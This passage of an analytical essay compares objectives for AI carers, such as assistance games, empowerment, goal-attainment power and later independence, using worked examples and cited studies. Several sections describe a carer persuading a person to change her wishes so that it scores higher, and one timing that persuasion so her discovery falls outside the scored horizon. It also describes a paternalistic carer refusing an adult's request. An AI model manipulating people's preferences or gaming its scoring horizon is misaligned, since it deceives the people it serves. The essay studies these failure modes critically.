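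The objective is openly paternalistic when applied to adults. Suppose Bert, who is fifty, asks the carer to fill in his tax form. If he might ever have to do the form alone, the carer refuses and teaches him to do it instead. The lesson would take three miserable hours, but they fall in the developmental period, so the objective gives them no weight. A parent can tell a protesting child that she will be a better judge when she is an adult, but the carer can't give Bert that answer because he is already an adult.

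A designer could also give some weight to the cared-for person's present utility, or apply the objective only to skills that the person wants to keep. The second option seems better, and it fits Christian's view that a carer must accept people as they are. But the carer then has to learn which skills the person wants to keep, so for adults this option needs to build on something like an assistance game. It also helps less with the gambler, who may not want to learn to stop.

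### When the carer never leaves

Unlike a parent, a machine might stay forever. The autonomous period would then have no steps, so every policy would score 0 and the objective could not be used to choose between them.

Letting the carer choose when to leave doesn't fully solve this. Suppose Mia and her father have 110 mornings to divide between practice together and mornings when she ties her shoes alone, and she never fails after 16 mornings of practice. Her total score for mornings alone is highest if he leaves then, and she ties her shoes 94 times without him. He would lose nothing by staying for 50 mornings if the designer scored her average morning alone instead. Under the total score, he has a reason to leave because each extra morning of practice leaves one fewer for independence, but a designer can easily remove that reason by choosing a different score.

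Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill changes when the help remains available. A person has a skill level between 0 and 1 and hands some share of tasks to an AI. Doing tasks raises skill and handing them over lowers it. The person delegates more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse.

The model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and a person's skill decays twice as strongly through disuse as it grows through practice. A person who also starts at 0.5 recovers full skill if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and loses the skill entirely if they delegate more. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the same person's threshold is below one ninth. A better assistant therefore puts the person's skill at greater risk, even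 though results may improve for a while.

The model isn't calibrated to real people, and it assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect. If the AI were better than a person could ever be, the loss of skill wouldn't show in the results until the AI stopped working. In the model, skill settles at two thirds instead of collapsing if the share of delegated tasks stays fixed at one fifth, so a carer that never leaves could protect the person by not letting its share of the work grow.

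People who rely on machines may gradually lose more than skill. Stuart Russell has warned of people becoming passengers on a cruise ship run by machines, no longer able to maintain their own civilization. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Scot Rousse argues that the deeper loss would be the ability to care about anything. He treats this ability as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and keeping promises with others. An assistant that drafts every difficult letter removes a chance to practice several of them. Rousse offers no measure or experiment, but his argument exposes a gap in the two-period sum, which takes the learner's utility as given. Under that sum, a competent adult to whom very little mattered would score as highly as any other, provided she got the little she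 wanted.

For Anna, the aim has to change from building capacity to preserving it, a shift Kleiman-Weiner describes in care for elderly people. Suppose again that each glass the carer fetches reduces her chance of managing the walk by a hundredth of its current value. She manages 90% of trips and the carer 99%, so if she fetches 70 glasses herself, she gets about 6 fewer drinks than if the carer fetched them. But her chance of managing the walk stays at 90% instead of falling to roughly 45%. If both periods count, walking is better for her only if she will later have to fetch at least 14 glasses alone. A 10% chance that the carer breaks down for good just before her next 140 glasses would be enough, so a designer could justify having her walk by making the carer plan for its own failure, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for theirs.

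That argument no longer applies if she will soon be unable to walk whatever anyone does. Christian concedes that hospice care can't prepare a person for independence, but thinks it keeps some of the same spirit, because the carer still prepares the person for an experience of their own. That seems hard to express as utility in a later period. Someone in the last week of life needs pain relief and perhaps a sherry now, and an objective that counts only what happens after the carer has gone gives no reason to provide either.

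## What would each objective choose in the same situation?

It isn't clear how often the objectives for care would disagree in everyday situations. The invented case below applies the main ones to the same situation, as Carroll and colleagues did with their eight objectives. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

Anna wants to sit in the garden (probability 0.6) or on the balcony (0.4). Her wish can change from day to day, with the same odds. Getting her wish is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. This morning the carer can do one of five things:

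- take her to the garden without asking;
- persuade her to want the garden, which always works and lasts, and then take her there;
- ask her and take her where she says, at a cost of 0.05 for the bother;
- open both doors, so that she gets where she wants 90% of the time and otherwise stays where she is;
- coach her, so that she succeeds 50% of the time today and 90% of the time when alone later, compared with 60% without coaching.

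| Score | Garden, unasked | Persuade | Ask | Open doors | Coach | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding reward, guessed from the carer's own tastes | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Garden, unasked |
| Welfare by her final wants | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Persuade |
| Assistance game | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Empowerment, if speech counts (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Ask |
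| Empowerment, if only movement counts (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Open doors |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 | Ask |
| Success alone on a later day | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Coach |

In the first row, the carer likes gardens and dislikes balconies, and assumes Anna does too. Persuading her scores no higher than taking her to the garden and is more work. The assistance game uses the wish she woke up with, which the carer can't alter. Goal-attainment power counts only the garden and the balcony as goals and squares her chance of reaching each, so opening the doors scores log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70.

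Each of the five actions is best by at least one score, but some of the margins are small. Scored by Anna's final wants, persuasion beats asking only by the 0.05 deducted for asking. The assistance game removes this reward for persuasion but doesn't penalize it. Persuading her scores 0.60, the same as taking her to the garden unasked.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how the best action changes with the assumptions. "Garden" means taking her there unasked, and empowerment here counts speech.

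| Change | Final wants | Assistance game | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | Success alone later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Persuade | Ask | Ask | Ask | Coach |
| Anna can't answer | Persuade | Doors | Doors | Doors | Coach |
| She can't answer and the doors are stuck | Persuade | Garden | Coach | Garden | Coach |
| The carer leaves tonight and two later days count | Coach | Coach | Coach | Coach | Coach |
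| The carer mishears 7% of answers | Persuade | Doors | Doors | Ask | Coach |
| Anna names the wrong place 7% of the time | Persuade | Doors | Ask | Ask | Coach |
| The balcony is dangerous (1 in 500) | Persuade | Ask | Ask | Garden | Coach |
| The carer also counts a neighbour who needs the wheelchair | Doors | Doors | Doors | Doors | Coach |

### What she can do

If Anna can't answer, asking is useless, so the carers that would have asked her open the doors instead. An empowering carer does the same if it can't register her answers. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its method needs access to the person's actions, which may be hard to observe. A carer that tracks Anna's footsteps but not her words would score asking at 0 bits, even though she gets exactly what she asks for.

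If the doors are stuck too, the two measures of power rank the options differently. Coaching gives her 0.5 bits of empowerment, while taking her to the garden gives her none. Taking her to the garden gives her more goal-attainment power, because that measure ranks one certain destination above two that each depend on a 50% chance. The assistant in the assistance game would also take her to the garden, but only because she probably wants to go there.

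If being asked annoyed Anna enough to lower her reward by more than 0.1, the assistance game would favour opening the doors without asking. The two measures of power would still favour asking, however annoyed she was, because annoyance doesn't reduce what she can bring about.

### How long the carer stays

Suppose the carer leaves tonight and Anna then spends n days alone. In the assistance game, asking is worth 0.95 + 0.6n and coaching is worth 0.5 + 0.9n, so coaching is better when n is at least 2. Coaching is also the better choice by the other scores in the second table for those values of n. The goal-attainment power score uses Heitzig and Potham's penalties over time, with their inequality settings at 1 and no discounting.

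The carer that guesses from its own tastes is an exception. When later days count, it switches from taking Anna to the garden to persuading her, because she will then keep heading for the garden after the carer has gone.

If the carer stays and can ask every day, coaching is never the best choice in the assistance game, because it loses 0.45 today and gains nothing later. Coaching becomes worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the carer will leave and Anna will have to manage alone for the next 30 days.

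Whether persuasion scores higher than asking also depends on the horizon. Suppose that persuading Anna takes the whole first day, and that the carer's score is based on what she wants at each moment. Over T days, persuading her on the first day scores T − 1 and asking every day scores 0.95T, so persuasion is ahead from day 21. If she finds out on the evening of day 30 and refuses all help afterwards, asking is ahead again from day 32. As with clickbait, the score includes the delayed loss if the horizon is long enough. A craftier carer would time the persuasion so that she found out too late to affect the score.

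### A coach that could leave at any moment

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a coach that aims to make learners independent. It teaches people to race a simulated drone through gates by blending their commands with those of an expert program, adjusting from moment to moment how much the expert contributes. Its objective, the *Value of Independence*, is the learner's expected performance if the coach stopped helping now. Estimating this takes a lot of computation, so in training the researchers rewarded the coach for improvements in a simulated learner's skill.

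The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to this coach, to one that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, or to a copilot that corrected them as little as it could while keeping them safe and on course. After about 40 minutes of practice, average lap times without help had fallen by 27.9% with this coach, 11.3% with the fixed schedule and 6.2% with the copilot. With 11 people per group, these differences could still be due to chance. The researchers tested people in the same session as the practice, so the results don't show whether the skill lasted.

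The Value of Independence is 0.9 for coaching and 0.6 for every other action, whether or not the carer ever leaves. It can therefore rank actions even if the carer stays, unlike the objective that scores Anna only after the carer has gone. But if the carer does stay, choosing the highest-scoring action would make Anna practise for a departure that never comes.

Wang and colleagues argue that coaching can't be an assistance game, because the learner wants to do well now, with help, while the coach wants her to do well alone. But in Anna's case, a shared reward is enough to produce coaching, because it includes the days she will spend alone. The conflict they describe arises if Anna would rather have an easy outing today.

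### Misheard answers and wrong answers

If the carer mishears Anna, it takes her to the wrong place. In the assistance game, opening the doors becomes better than asking once the carer mishears more than 5% of answers. With empowerment, the switch comes at about 1.3%, because even rare errors leave an observer unsure what she said. With goal-attainment power, asking stays better up to 10%.

Above that level, the goal-attainment carer could ask again until it heard two matching answers. If it misheard 15% of answers, this would raise its accuracy from 85% to 97%, and asking would again be better than opening the doors. In the assistance game, the repeated questions would reduce the reward too much, and opening the doors would still be the better choice.

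Only empowerment depends on whether Anna or the carer makes the error. If Anna sometimes says "garden" when she means "balcony", her empowerment is still 1 bit, because channel capacity assumes that she makes the best use of her words. The assistance game and goal-attainment power both include a model of her mistakes, so her mistakes affect them the same way as the carer's.

### A loose railing

Suppose the balcony railing is loose until tomorrow, and a visit today carries a 1 in 500 chance of a fall that would keep Anna in bed for a year. If she doesn't fall, the carer will stay and ask her every day. In the assistance game, a fall would lose her 365 × 0.95, or about 347. Asking takes her to the balcony 40% of the time, so the average loss is 0.4 × 347/500 ≈ 0.28. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.28 = 0.67, still more than the 0.60 for taking her to the garden.

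The goal-attainment carer takes Anna to the garden without asking, because its penalties grow steeply as a person's power falls. It would ask only if the risk were below about 1 in 580, compared with about 1 in 400 for the assistance game and 1 in 150 for empowerment. Only the assistance game would take account of how Anna feels about the risk.

That calculation counts staying where she is as one of Anna's possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham require. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement, so a person who can attain no goal has a power of minus infinity. A carer using that version with Heitzig and Potham's penalties would rule out any visit to the balcony that carried even the slightest risk of leaving Anna unable to attain any goal.

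The carer that scores only her later success on her own would coach her even if every visit to the balcony ended in a fall. She would reach the balcony in only one lesson in five (0.4 × 0.5), while the lesson raises her chance of success on each later day from 0.6 to 0.9. Over a year on her own, she would still average 0.8 × 0.9 × 365 ≈ 263 successful outings with coaching, compared with 219 without it.

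### One wheelchair for two people

Now suppose the carer uses the only wheelchair whenever it takes Anna anywhere, and her neighbour Bert needs it for an outing. If the objective scores only Anna, each carer acts as before, and every carer that asks or persuades leaves Bert without it. An empowering carer that counts only movement would open the doors and leave the wheelchair free, but only because that happens to serve Anna. In the grid worlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, harm to the bystander also depended partly on what happened to serve the user.

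In the assistance game, if the carer counts Bert's outing equally, opening the doors scores 0.9 + 1 and asking scores 0.95 + 0. Anna loses only 0.05, so Bert would get the wheelchair even if he hardly cared about going out. If the carer relies on what each of them reports, both have a reason to exaggerate, which is the problem Fickinger and colleagues studied. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the same settings as before, Bert also gets the wheelchair, because no gain to Anna could outweigh his loss.

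### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the apparent conflict between helping Anna now and preparing her to manage alone comes from the choice of time horizon. All five scores in the second table favour coaching once they cover today and the same two days alone. A designer choosing between an assistance game and a later-independence objective should therefore first ask how long the carer will stay and how certain that is.

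The choice between asking and opening the doors depends mostly on the action set and the human model. It changes with whether speech counts as an action, how well the carer hears and how often Anna misspeaks. An engineer could measure all of these without deciding what care is.

Whether a carer gains by persuading Anna depends on its objective, even when the horizon, actions and model of Anna are the same. A carer scored by what she wants at the end gains by persuading her, but one scored by what she wanted when she woke up does not. How much risk to allow her and whether Bert counts are also choices about what to value.

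The two measures of power can rank states differently even when everything else is equal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 starting states, in which a perfectly rational person made a single choice among eight actions with five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so nothing like the panel of coloured lamps could raise empowerment without helping anyone. Empowerment and a score that rises with goal-attainment power ranked two states from the same environment the same way only about 79% of the time.
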